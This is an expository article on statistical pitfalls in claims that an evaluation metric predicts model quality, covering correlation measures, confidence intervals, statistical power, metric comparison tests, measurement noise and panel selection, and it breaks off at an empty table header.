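# Statistical pitfalls in claims that an evaluation metric predicts downstream model quality

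## What it means for a metric to predict model quality

An evaluation metric assigns a score to a machine-learning model or to its output. Developers favour metrics that are quick and inexpensive to compute. A program can count the words that a machine translation shares with a reference translation in a fraction of a second, while a bilingual reader needs minutes and must be paid. Developers care about the count only because they expect it to predict something harder to measure, such as how people would rate the translations, how well the model would do after further training, or whether it would behave safely in use. The quality that a metric is meant to predict is the outcome.

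To justify relying on the metric, researchers run a validation study. They obtain both the metric and the outcome for several models and calculate how closely the two agree. The models compared form the panel, and n is the number of models in it. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, treated the use of any such metric as wholly dependent on such studies. The practice is still standard. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, automated the search for a metric. Their software writes candidate metrics with a language model, adds others from a bank of 48, and uses regression to weight them so that the combined score matches human feedback, using fewer than 100 pieces of feedback.

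Psychologists have long tested questionnaires in the same way, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed their terms. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test's scores predict or correlate with an outside outcome that the tested trait should affect. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, give the example of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, which would have criterion validity if a model's score predicted its accuracy in diagnosing real patients. Convergent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity is the degree to which it agrees less with tests of different things. A metric can have criterion validity but lack discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*,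 ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as rankings on tests of the same ability. A reasoning benchmark with this problem might well predict human ratings of reasoning, but it would also predict ratings of many other abilities.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose six models have the scores below. Each score is an average over many answers, both scales run from 0 to 100, and rank 1 is the lowest score.

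| Model | Metric | Human rating | Metric rank | Rating rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 56 | 52 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 58 | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 54 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 62 | 46 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 64 | 50 | 6 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 to +1. Writing x for the metric, y for the rating and a bar for the mean, the formula is

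r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The mean metric score is 55 and the mean rating is 45. Model A is 25 points below both means, so it adds 625 to the numerator, and the other five models together add 113. Each sum of squares in the denominator is 790, so r = 738/790, or 0.93.

The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences here are 0, 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.26.

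Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the outcome. Six models make fifteen pairs. The metric correctly orders all five pairs that contain A, but only four of the other ten (B–D, C–D, C–F and E–F). Its pairwise accuracy is therefore nine out of fifteen, or 60%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. Many papers instead report Kendall's τ, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs. When there are no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so here it is 0.20.

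A study could thus report 0.93, 0.26 or 60% for the same twelve numbers. Pearson's r is high because it depends on the distances between values, and one model is far below the rest. r can also be lower than ρ. If the metric rises in equal steps from 1 to 6 while the outcome doubles at each step from 1 to 32, both give the same order and ρ is 1, but r is only 0.91.

Researchers have disagreed about which measure to prefer. Wei recommended Pearson's correlation, then the emerging consensus in the Conference on Machine Translation's yearly metrics contest, partly because ranks discard how far apart the scores are. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, argued for pairwise accuracy because a team choosing a translation system needs to know which of two is better. Several metrics also had different value ranges for different language pairs, which made correlations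 over the pooled score differences hard to trust. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU, the word-matching metric that had dominated the field, agreed with human raters on the better system 74.6% of the time, and COMET, a metric built on a trained neural network, did so 83.4% of the time. One weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it gives a pair of nearly equal systems the same weight as a pair with a clear winner. When the researchers kept only the 1,717 pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, agreement rose to 88.2% for BLEU and 96.5% for COMET.

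### Models or answers as the unit

All these measures require a choice of what counts as a data point. In a model-level correlation (translation researchers say "system-level"), each point is one model, and its scores are averages over many answers. In an answer-level correlation, each point is a single answer. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both. The model-level formula averages each model's scores first, then computes one correlation across models. The answer-level formula computes a correlation across models for each prompt, then averages those correlations over the prompts.

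A metric can agree with people on most prompts and still rank two models wrongly, while a metric that agrees on fewer prompts ranks them correctly. Suppose people compare models X and Y on 100 prompts and prefer X's answer on 60 of them. One metric agrees with people on 80 prompts, but all 20 of its errors go against X, so it gives X only 40 wins and ranks Y higher. Another metric agrees on only 60 prompts, but it has the same error rate on X's wins as on Y's. It gets 36 of X's 60 wins right and wrongly gives X 16 of Y's 40, so X comes out ahead, 52 to 48. Averaging over prompts lets errors in opposite directions offset each other, but it does not reduce the effect of errors that all favor one model.

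In practice, weak answer-level agreement often accompanies strong model-level agreement. Wei reported that BLEU's correlation with human judgment of translations into English was above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across sentences. In search engine evaluation, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) included a baseline that assumed non-relevance instead of judging documents. The baseline's labels agreed with human labels less often than expected by chance, yet the resulting ranking of search systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

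*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how well AI judges matched human users on individual pairs of answers and on the ranking of models, using the same data. Five AI models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Every judge had low agreement with the users' votes, with a Cohen's κ between 0.05 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the human ranking of the nine models varied much more, from a Kendall's τ of 0.17 to 0.89, which means the judges put between about 21 and 34 of the 36 model pairs in the human order. The judges with the highest κ also produced the best rankings, so κ was useful for choosing a judge, but it was a poor guide to how good that judge's ranking would be. A single user's vote per pair is a noisy standard, which may have lowered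 all the κ values.

Evidence for the reverse case, in which a metric scores individual answers well but ranks models poorly, is weaker. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found that every sentence-level correlation between metrics and human ratings was statistically significant, the highest being 0.73, but only one system-level correlation was. However, a study has far fewer systems than sentences, so a correlation of the same size can be significant across sentences but not across systems. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They ranked AI judges by their accuracy on single answers, then by the quality of the model rankings the judges produced from the same prompts and models, and the two orders differed substantially. A developer who picks the judge that is most accurate on single answers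 may therefore miss the one that ranks models best.

### Three uses of a metric

People use metrics to rank unrelated models, as on a public leaderboard; to choose between close variants, such as two training runs that differ in one setting; and as a training target, by selecting outputs or adjusting the model to raise the score. Most validation studies use a panel of assorted models from different developers, so they test how well the metric ranks unrelated models.

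The invented table shows why that evidence does not extend to close variants. The metric correctly orders all five pairs that include the weak model A, but fewer than half of the remaining ten. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found a similar pattern in real data in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. When they used all pairs of systems, ROUGE, a metric that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference, had a Kendall's τ of 0.45 with human ratings on one dataset and 0.73 on another. When they kept only the pairs within half a ROUGE point of each other, which was the average improvement that recent summarization papers claimed, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0.

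Few pairs were that close (about 24 of 120 in the first dataset), and the human ratings may have been too noisy to separate them. To deal with the noise, Gao and colleagues excluded every pair of models whose human scores had overlapping confidence intervals. Agreement still fell steeply as the gaps narrowed, for almost every combination of judge and method they tried. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a paper on search evaluation, treats it as an open question whether AI judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

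Evidence that a metric correctly ranks close variants of one model does not show that it correctly ranks unrelated models. Close variants tend to use similar wording, so a metric that penalises that wording lowers all their scores by similar amounts and leaves their order unchanged. When the metric compares unrelated models, the same bias favours those that word things differently. Wei noted that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgment of rule-based translation systems, and correlations rose in studies that left such systems out.

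A metric that predicts quality across an ordinary panel of models may not work as a training target, because optimisation reinforces whatever raises the score, including features that people do not value, and the panel contains no models optimised for the metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) showed that selecting translations by a metric distorts that metric's relation to human scores and also inflates the scores of similar metrics.

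### From a correlation to a recommendation

In a typical validation study, researchers conclude that a metric should be used because it correlates with the outcome in their panel. That conclusion requires five further premises.

1. The estimate is precise. The correlation in the panel is close to the one that a much larger set of comparable models would give, which is doubtful when n is six or ten.
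2. The panel resembles the models to be judged, in kind and in how far apart they are in quality. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, point out that the appropriate metric may depend on which systems one compares, and that a metric can become unreliable as models improve.
3. No common cause explains the result. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so almost any test of ability may correlate with almost any other across a panel of mixed sizes. Size is then a confounder, a variable that influences both metric and outcome.
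4. The models count as separate evidence. Ten models fine-tuned from one base model are closer to one observation than to ten. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families, of which their 53 models made up 31, when they calculated their uncertainty.
5. Nobody picked the analysis for its result. The room for choice can be very large. With one judge, one set of prompts and the same 18 models, Gao and colleagues obtained Spearman correlations from 0.18 to 0.90, depending on how they collected and combined the judge's scores.

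How much each premise matters depends on how the metric will be used. If model size drives both the metric and the downstream score, this common cause is fairly harmless for someone who wants a rough ranking of models that vary in size as the panel did. But the correlation does not help someone choose between two models of equal size, and it does not justify training on the metric, because raising the score does not make the model larger. Imprecision and a hand-picked analysis undermine every use, because they leave it unclear whether there was a meaningful correlation.

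### Three kinds of replication

A replication is a new test of a validation claim, and it can take three forms. In a reanalysis, researchers recalculate the result from the same scores for the same models, using either the original method or another reasonable one. A replication with new models keeps the metric and the outcome but uses a different set of models. A replication with a new outcome tests whether a metric that predicted one outcome, such as the ratings of paid annotators, also predicts another, such as performance after training. Some philosophers of science would call this last form an extension rather than a replication.

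A claim that a metric predicts model quality can be checked by reanalysing the original data, testing new models or measuring a new outcome, and it can pass some of these checks and fail others. Reanalysis can expose an arithmetic error, a single influential model or a convenient choice of formula, but it can't show whether the result depends on a peculiarity of the original set of models. Testing new models can show that. Measuring a new outcome can reveal that the annotators were rewarding length or polish instead of quality, which the other two checks would miss.

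*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises a programme in which 865 researchers re-examined published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. When they repeated the original analyses of 143 papers on the original data, 74% gave at least approximately the same result. When independent analysts applied their own methods to the data of 100 papers, 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion. With new data, only 49% of 164 papers replicated, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. These rates may not apply to machine learning. But the programme also found that the different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a claim that has survived a reanalysis may still fail on new models.

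## How little a correlation over a few models can show

The influential paper *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Papineni et al., 2002) tested its metric on only five translators. Three were commercial programs and two were people, all working from Chinese into English. BLEU's Pearson correlation with the average human rating was 0.99 for a group of raters who read only the English and 0.96 for a group who could also read the Chinese.

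These coefficients describe how well BLEU matched the ratings given to five particular translators. Developers wanted to use BLEU on other systems, so they needed the correlation across a much larger set, and five data points give only a very uncertain estimate of it.

### The Fisher interval

Suppose a panel is a random sample of n models from a large population where the true correlation between metric and outcome is R. The sample correlation r varies between panels, with a standard deviation of roughly (1 − R²)/√n, so it varies less when R is near 1 than when R is near 0. Its distribution is also skewed when R is near 1, because r cannot exceed 1.

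The statistician Ronald Fisher used a function f(r) whose spread hardly depends on R. A small change in r changes f(r) by f′(r) times as much, so the standard deviation of f(r) is roughly f′(R)(1 − R²)/√n. The R terms cancel if f′(R) = 1/(1 − R²), and the function with that derivative is

atanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

When the scores are normally distributed, atanh r is approximately normal too, with a standard deviation close to 1/√(n − 3). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The function tanh reverses atanh, so the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is

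tanh(atanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

For BLEU's correlation of 0.96, atanh r is 1.946 and the margin is 1.96/√2, or 1.386. This gives limits of 0.560 and 3.332, which convert back to correlations of 0.51 and 0.997. For the correlation of 0.99, the same steps give an interval of 0.85 to 0.999. The table shows the intervals for three values of r.

| Models in panel | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
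| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.9 over six models is thus compatible with both a nearly perfect metric and a barely useful one. Rank correlations are even less certain. For Spearman's ρ, the usual adjustment multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + ρ²/2), which lowers the bottom of the interval for 0.9 over six models from 0.33 to 0.13.

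At such sizes the formula is only approximate. The standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) becomes accurate as n grows, and the derivation assumes normally distributed scores, which can't be checked with five points. BLEU's panel probably violated that assumption, because the two people scored far above the three programs, forming two clusters. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied panels of 16 to 58 summarization systems and found that neither the metric scores nor the human ratings were normal in general. The formula also assumes the panel is a random sample, but researchers usually compare whichever models they can get.

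Estimating a correlation reliably takes a large panel of models, even when the data are normal. Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, generated 1,000 normally distributed points with a correlation of 0.80 and drew smaller samples from them. The sample correlations stabilized only at around 100 points. Even at that size, the Fisher interval for an r of 0.80 runs from 0.72 to 0.86.

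### Low power and exaggerated results

Many validation studies report only that the correlation is statistically significant, without an interval. Significance usually means that a correlation at least as far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the metric and outcome were unrelated. A study's power is its probability of reaching significance when a real correlation exists. The next table gives the smallest significant Pearson correlation and approximately how large the true correlation must be for a study to have 80% power, the conventional target.

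| Models in panel | Smallest significant r | True correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Wei advised researchers to include at least five systems, arguing that fewer cannot give a significant correlation, but this is true only of rank correlations. Four models have 24 possible orders, so a perfect positive or negative rank correlation has a 2 in 24 (8%) chance of occurring by luck, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Pearson's r can reach significance with three models if they lie almost exactly on a line. Even with five models, a significant rank correlation is unlikely unless the true correlation is very high.

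A null result from a study with low power is only weak evidence against a correlation. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, ranked five models by the intensity of their safety training and tested whether that ranking predicted how differently the models treated questions framed as coming from a layperson or a physician. The rank correlation was 0.10, but with five models only a value of about 0.9 or more would have been significant. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 over six models, with an interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, and rightly treats it as inconclusive. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would have required about 29 models.

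Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. Suppose a metric's true correlation is 0.5 and many teams each test it on six models. About one team in six will get a significant result. Every significant positive correlation will be at least 0.81, so all of those teams will overstate the true value by more than 60%. If only those teams publish, every published correlation will be too high. With 50 models, the threshold for significance falls to 0.28, almost every team passes it, and the published values centre near 0.5.

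Correlations that barely pass the significance threshold are especially suspect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.45 between capability and one measure of safety over 21 models, just past the threshold for that number of models. Over 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16.

A larger panel of models removes much of this problem. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a metric for how well image models will handle unfamiliar data, used 27 models. Its simulations put the power at about 0.68 for a true rank correlation of 0.5 and above 0.96 for 0.7. The paper also calculates power at its own observed correlations, 0.905 to 0.984, and gets more than 0.998. That calculation is circular, because a high observed correlation produces high power even if luck inflated it. The result is strong without it, since the Spearman version of Fisher's formula gives a confidence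 interval of 0.77 to 0.96 for the lowest observed correlation, 0.905.

Statistical significance is a weak test of a metric, because almost any plausible measure of translation quality has some positive correlation with human judgment. A developer wants to know whether the correlation is high enough, or higher than that of the metric already in use.

### Comparing two metrics on the same models

A paper that proposes a metric usually claims that the new metric correlates better with human ratings than an older one does. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, pointed out that researchers rarely tested whether that difference was significant. Testing each correlation against zero is not enough, because the new metric's correlation can be just above the significance threshold and the old one's just below it without a significant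 difference between them.

The usual test for a difference between two correlations assumes that they come from separate samples. But two metrics scored on the same models share a sample, and their errors tend to be similar. If the sample happens to include a model that both metrics score too high, both correlations fall, and the gap between them changes less than either one does. The usual test therefore overstates the uncertainty of the gap.

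The Williams test takes the relation between the metrics into account. Let a be the new metric's correlation with human ratings, b the old metric's, and c the correlation between the two metrics. The test statistic is

t = (a − b)√[(n − 1)(1 + c)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ((a + b)²/4)(1 − c)³]

where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. Researchers compare t with a t distribution that has n − 3 degrees of freedom.

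Over twelve models, one metric might correlate with downstream quality at a = 0.95 and another at b = 0.85. If the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.90, t is 2.13, above the one-sided threshold of 1.83. If they correlate at only 0.70, t is 1.77 and the same gap is not significant. Fisher's test for separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.11 in both cases.

Graham and Baldwin applied the Williams test to the metrics in the 2012 contest of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. Only 34% significantly outperformed BLEU for a given language pair, and none did so for every pair. For Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. The contest's organisers later adopted the test and declared a metric a winner if no other metric significantly outperformed it. Wei reported that nine metrics shared the win for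 Chinese to English in 2017.

The Williams test can miss large differences between metrics when correlations are modest, so a tie of this kind does not mean that the nine metrics are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE with a damaged version that used only a random part of each summary. The test almost never identified the intact version as better, even when the damaged one used very little of the summary. In German-to-English translation, where correlations averaged 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers lowered all the correlations so that they averaged 0.6, it found three.

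They recommended a permutation test. The test puts the two metrics' scores on a common scale, randomly decides for each summary whether to swap them, and then recalculates the gap between the correlations. If few of the shuffled data sets produce a gap as large as the real one, the difference is significant. This test detected the damaged metric much more often. It assumes that two equally good metrics would be interchangeable score by score, which is a stronger condition than equal correlations.

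### Uncertainty about models and about test items

A model-level correlation comes from a grid of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test item, such as a document to summarize. Both the models and the test items are samples, and the sampling error from one can be small even when the error from the other is large.

Deutsch and colleagues used bootstrapping to separate the effect of the choice of documents from that of the choice of systems. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws a new data set from the original, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation. The middle 95% of these correlations form the 95% confidence interval. Resampling the documents while keeping the same systems shows how the correlation might change if those systems summarized other documents. Resampling the systems shows how it might change with other systems, and resampling both allows for both changes.

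To compare the methods, the researchers split each data set's systems and documents in half, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the other half's correlation. They repeated this 1,000 times with QAEval, a metric that scores summaries by question answering. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the other half's Pearson correlation.

| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
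|---|---|---|---|
| New documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| New systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| New documents and systems | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues held that a 95% confidence interval from one half of the data should ideally contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time, and they recommended resampling both systems and documents. That standard is too strict, because a confidence interval is meant to contain the true correlation, and the other half's correlation is only a noisy estimate of it. A sound 95% interval contains a second, equally precise estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the Fisher formula and resampling only systems did fairly well, while resampling both gave wider intervals than necessary on two of the data sets. Resampling only documents failed by either standard, so the choice of systems added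 more uncertainty than the choice of documents.

The intervals from resampling both were wide even for ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences. The interval for its Kendall's τ with human ratings was 0.49 to 0.74 over 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 over 16. With 16 systems, then, ROUGE-2 might order fewer than half of the pairs of systems correctly, or more than nine in ten.

Adding test items reduces the random error in each model's average score, but it cannot make up for a shortage of models. With unlimited items, a researcher would know the exact correlation over the six models tested, but would learn nothing more about other models. If r is 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation in the wider population of models still starts at about 0.33.

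*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models, which score a language model's answers, match individual users' preferences. Its validation study compares six reward models' accuracy on the benchmark with a downstream outcome. Each accuracy is based on 767 to 1,074 examples, with a margin of error of about three or four percentage points, and the paper defends the correlation on the grounds that the rankings are statistically robust. These margins support the order of the six models on the benchmark, but they don't show whether six other models would have the same relation to the outcome.

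Bootstrapping is also limited when a panel has few models. In a panel of five, nearly 10% of bootstrap samples contain only two distinct models, and the correlation in those samples is always +1 or −1 unless the two models tie. Bootstrapping avoids assuming normality, but it adds no information about untested models.

### Noise in the outcome

Human ratings vary with the rater and the day, and a trained model's accuracy varies with the random seed used in training. Ragano and colleagues cite a case in which the 95% interval around an average rating was 0.5 to 0.7 points wide with 24 raters and more than 1.5 points with six. This noise lowers correlations on average, so a weak correlation may be due to noisy outcome measurements rather than a poor metric.

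The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of a score's variation across models that would reappear in a repeat measurement. Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus random error, and that the errors in the metric and the outcome are independent. The errors increase the variance of each score but leave the covariance unchanged on average. If a score's reliability is 0.64, its true standard deviation is √0.64, or 0.8, of the observed one. It follows that

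observed correlation = true correlation × √(metric reliability × outcome reliability)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the square root of the product of the metric's and the outcome's reliabilities is a ceiling on the correlation that researchers can expect to observe. With a perfectly reliable metric and an outcome reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.72. With only a few models, an observed correlation can still exceed the ceiling by chance.

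Averaging repeated ratings raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one rating has reliability q, the average of k ratings has reliability kq/[1 + (k − 1)q]. A single rating with a reliability of 0.3 would limit the correlation to 0.55, while the average of ten such ratings would have a reliability of 0.81 and limit it to 0.90. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because the same amount of error obscures small differences between models more than large ones.

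With only a few models, noise can create a correlation as easily as hide one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which examines errors that AI agents write into their own memory, first reported rank correlations of 0.92 over five models, using three random seeds per model. With 44 seeds, the same correlations fell to 0.50 and 0.31. The measure meant to predict the outcome differed between the models by 0.33 or more with three seeds but by less than 0.07 with 44, so most of the original ranking was noise. A different ranking in the same paper became perfect with the added seeds.

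Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by the ceiling that measurement noise sets, to estimate the true correlation. This corrects for the average effect of noise but widens the confidence interval. An r of 0.5 over 20 models has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77. If both measures are known to have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is also 0.8, so the corrected correlation is 0.63 and the interval becomes 0.09 to 0.96.

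The reliabilities are estimates too, and dividing by a poor estimate can give an impossible correlation. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) corrected the correlation between two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each, using two training seeds. In 70 classes the corrected value fell outside the range −1 to +1. The largest was about 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction modest. A validation study with six models has far less data for estimating a reliability than Li and Ni had with hundreds of images per class.

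The formula fails in the other direction when the metric and the outcome share errors. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two measures correlated at 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. Shared errors like these can raise the observed correlation above the true one, and dividing by a ceiling then inflates it further.

### An audit with 63 training runs

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-Off?*, reported both the reliability ceiling and the power of their study. They examined models trained both to answer questions about images and to generate them. During training, each task has a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would alter its error fastest. Many designers try to reduce conflict between the two gradients because they believe the finished model will then do better at both tasks.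 One metric of conflict is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is +1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The researchers trained small models on grids of coloured cells, using seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of data and three random seeds, for 63 runs. Each model's score was its average accuracy on the two tasks. If the designers were right, a higher cosine would go with a higher score. The cosine early in training had a rank correlation of −0.15 with the final score (interval −0.41 to 0.15). At the end of training, the correlation was −0.32 (interval −0.52 to −0.10).

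All three conflict metrics associate more conflict with better scores at the end of training, which is the opposite of what the designers expected. Jiang and colleagues describe these associations as inconsistent in sign because the correlation was negative for the cosine but +0.34 and +0.37 for the other two metrics. The signs differ because the cosine falls as conflict increases, while the other two metrics rise.

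The audit gives 0.36 as the smallest correlation that 63 runs could detect with 80% power. That figure appears to be on Fisher's transformed scale, and converts back to a correlation of 0.35. The observed correlation of −0.32 is smaller in magnitude, but its interval still excludes zero because a correlation across 63 runs needs to reach only about 0.25 in magnitude to be significant. The figure for 80% power is higher because a true correlation of 0.25 would be significant in only about half of all such studies.

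To estimate the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow, the researchers tested the finished models on five fresh sets of questions. Reliability was 0.98 for understanding and 1.00 for generation, which gave a ceiling of 0.99. Correcting for this moved the correlation only from −0.321 to −0.324, so noise in the test questions cannot explain the weak association. But the calculation combines the reliabilities of the outcome's two parts and omits that of the conflict metric, a cosine. If the cosine was noisy, the true ceiling was lower and the correction should have been larger.

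The early measurements do not rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, such as −0.4, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong one. The same 63 runs gave a correlation of −0.93 between final training loss and the outcome, so they were enough to detect a strong relation where one existed. The researchers also removed the conflict directly in additional runs, and the average score changed by 0.002, compared with a spread of 0.037 between seeds. This experiment is better evidence against the designers' belief than any of the correlations.

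### When a metric is steadier than people

Validation studies treat human ratings as the standard, so they count every disagreement against the metric. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) shows that the metric is sometimes right. It defines a system's true quality as the average of unlimited human ratings. An average of a few ratings is unbiased, meaning its errors cancel in the long run, but it varies a lot. A metric is biased because it consistently rewards some things people do not value, but its average score hardly changes from one set of test sentences to another.

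Suppose that system X is truly one point better than system Y on a 100-point scale. If the human estimate of that difference has a standard error of two points, it will rank Y above X 31% of the time. A metric with a bias of half a point towards Y and a standard error of a quarter of a point will be wrong about 2% of the time. If its bias were one and a half points, it would be wrong 98% of the time, and adding test sentences would make it wrong even more often.

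Wei and Jia measured both kinds of error with 1,324 pairs of translation systems. One metric they tested, BERTScore, compares the output with a reference translation using a neural network's representations of the words. It chose the better system as often as human evaluation did with about 600 ratings per system, and more often than human evaluation did with fewer. Its advantage was greatest for systems of similar quality. Human evaluation would need at least 10,000 ratings to detect a difference of one point, even if an ideal annotator gave every sentence its true average score. In 2019, the top five Chinese-to-English systems were less than three points apart.

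Summarization metrics did much worse. ROUGE's bias alone led to the wrong choice for 29% of system pairs, compared with 9% for BERTScore in translation, and low variance doesn't correct a bias that large. Wei and Jia also assumed that the raters, many of them crowdworkers, were unbiased. Professional linguists notice errors that crowdworkers miss, so a metric that predicts a large crowd's average better than a small crowd does may still rank systems differently from experts.

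The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how far apart the models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculated this number for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that already had many votes. Identifying the better model with 90% power required 26 decisive votes for a pair with the median gap and 395 for a pair with a gap at the tenth percentile. Pairs with clear differences tend to get more votes, so these figures are probably too low for models in general.

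Researchers can also combine human ratings with metric scores. They score a large set of a model's answers with the metric, have people rate a small part of the set, and use the difference between ratings and scores in that part to correct the metric's average for the whole set. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) tested this approach on translation systems with as few as 40 human-rated outputs and 800 that only the metric had scored. The correction estimates the metric's bias separately for each system, so it does not depend on a correlation over a handful of models. Its benefit depends on how closely metric scores correlate with human ratings across a model's answers. With plentiful metric scores and the best weighting, the share of human ratings saved equals the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the ratings.

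## How the choice of comparison models sets the result

The Fisher interval assumes that the models were drawn at random, but most panels consist of systems that entered a contest, models that researchers can download, or models that lead a ranking. These panels are also small. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, collected six popular datasets for testing text metrics, and each had between 5 and 16 systems. In a panel of that size, removing a single model can eliminate a strong correlation, and choosing the models by a different rule can reverse its sign.

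### One extreme model

Of the six invented models A to F, A is far worse than the rest on both the metric and the human rating. Removing A lowers Pearson's r from 0.93 to −0.30, but Spearman's ρ only from 0.26 to −0.30.

A short calculation shows how much one model can move r. Suppose n − 1 models have no correlation between metric and outcome, and their scores have a standard deviation of one unit on each scale. A further model lies D units below their mean on both scales. It adds D²(n − 1)/n to the numerator of r, which was zero, and the same amount to each sum of squares in the denominator, which was n − 1. The correlation becomes

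r = D²/(n + D²)

Suppose a metric and downstream quality are uncorrelated across nine models, and a tenth model is five standard deviations below their mean on both. The correlation across all ten models is then 25/35, or 0.71. If the tenth model is ten standard deviations below on both, the correlation is 0.91. If its quality is five standard deviations below the mean but the metric wrongly scores it five above, the correlation is −0.71. All of these correlations depend on whether the metric gave the one bad model a low score.

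### A narrow panel

When the models in a panel are close in quality, the correlation between metric and outcome shrinks, even if the metric is as accurate as before. To see why, suppose both scores are measured in standard deviations across a wide panel, where their correlation is r. The best straight-line prediction of the outcome is r times the metric score. This prediction has a variance of r², and the scatter around it has a variance of 1 − r².

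Now keep only models from a narrow stretch of the metric, where its standard deviation is u times the original. The predictable variance falls to r²u², but the scatter stays the same. The correlation is the standard deviation of the predictable part divided by that of the whole outcome, so in the narrow panel it is

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.9 and the narrow panel has 0.3 times the spread of the original, r′ = 0.27/√0.2629, or about 0.53. The formula also works for panels wider than the original, where u is above 1. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on the subject, calls this case range enhancement.

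| Original correlation | u = 0.3 | u = 0.5 | u = 2 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
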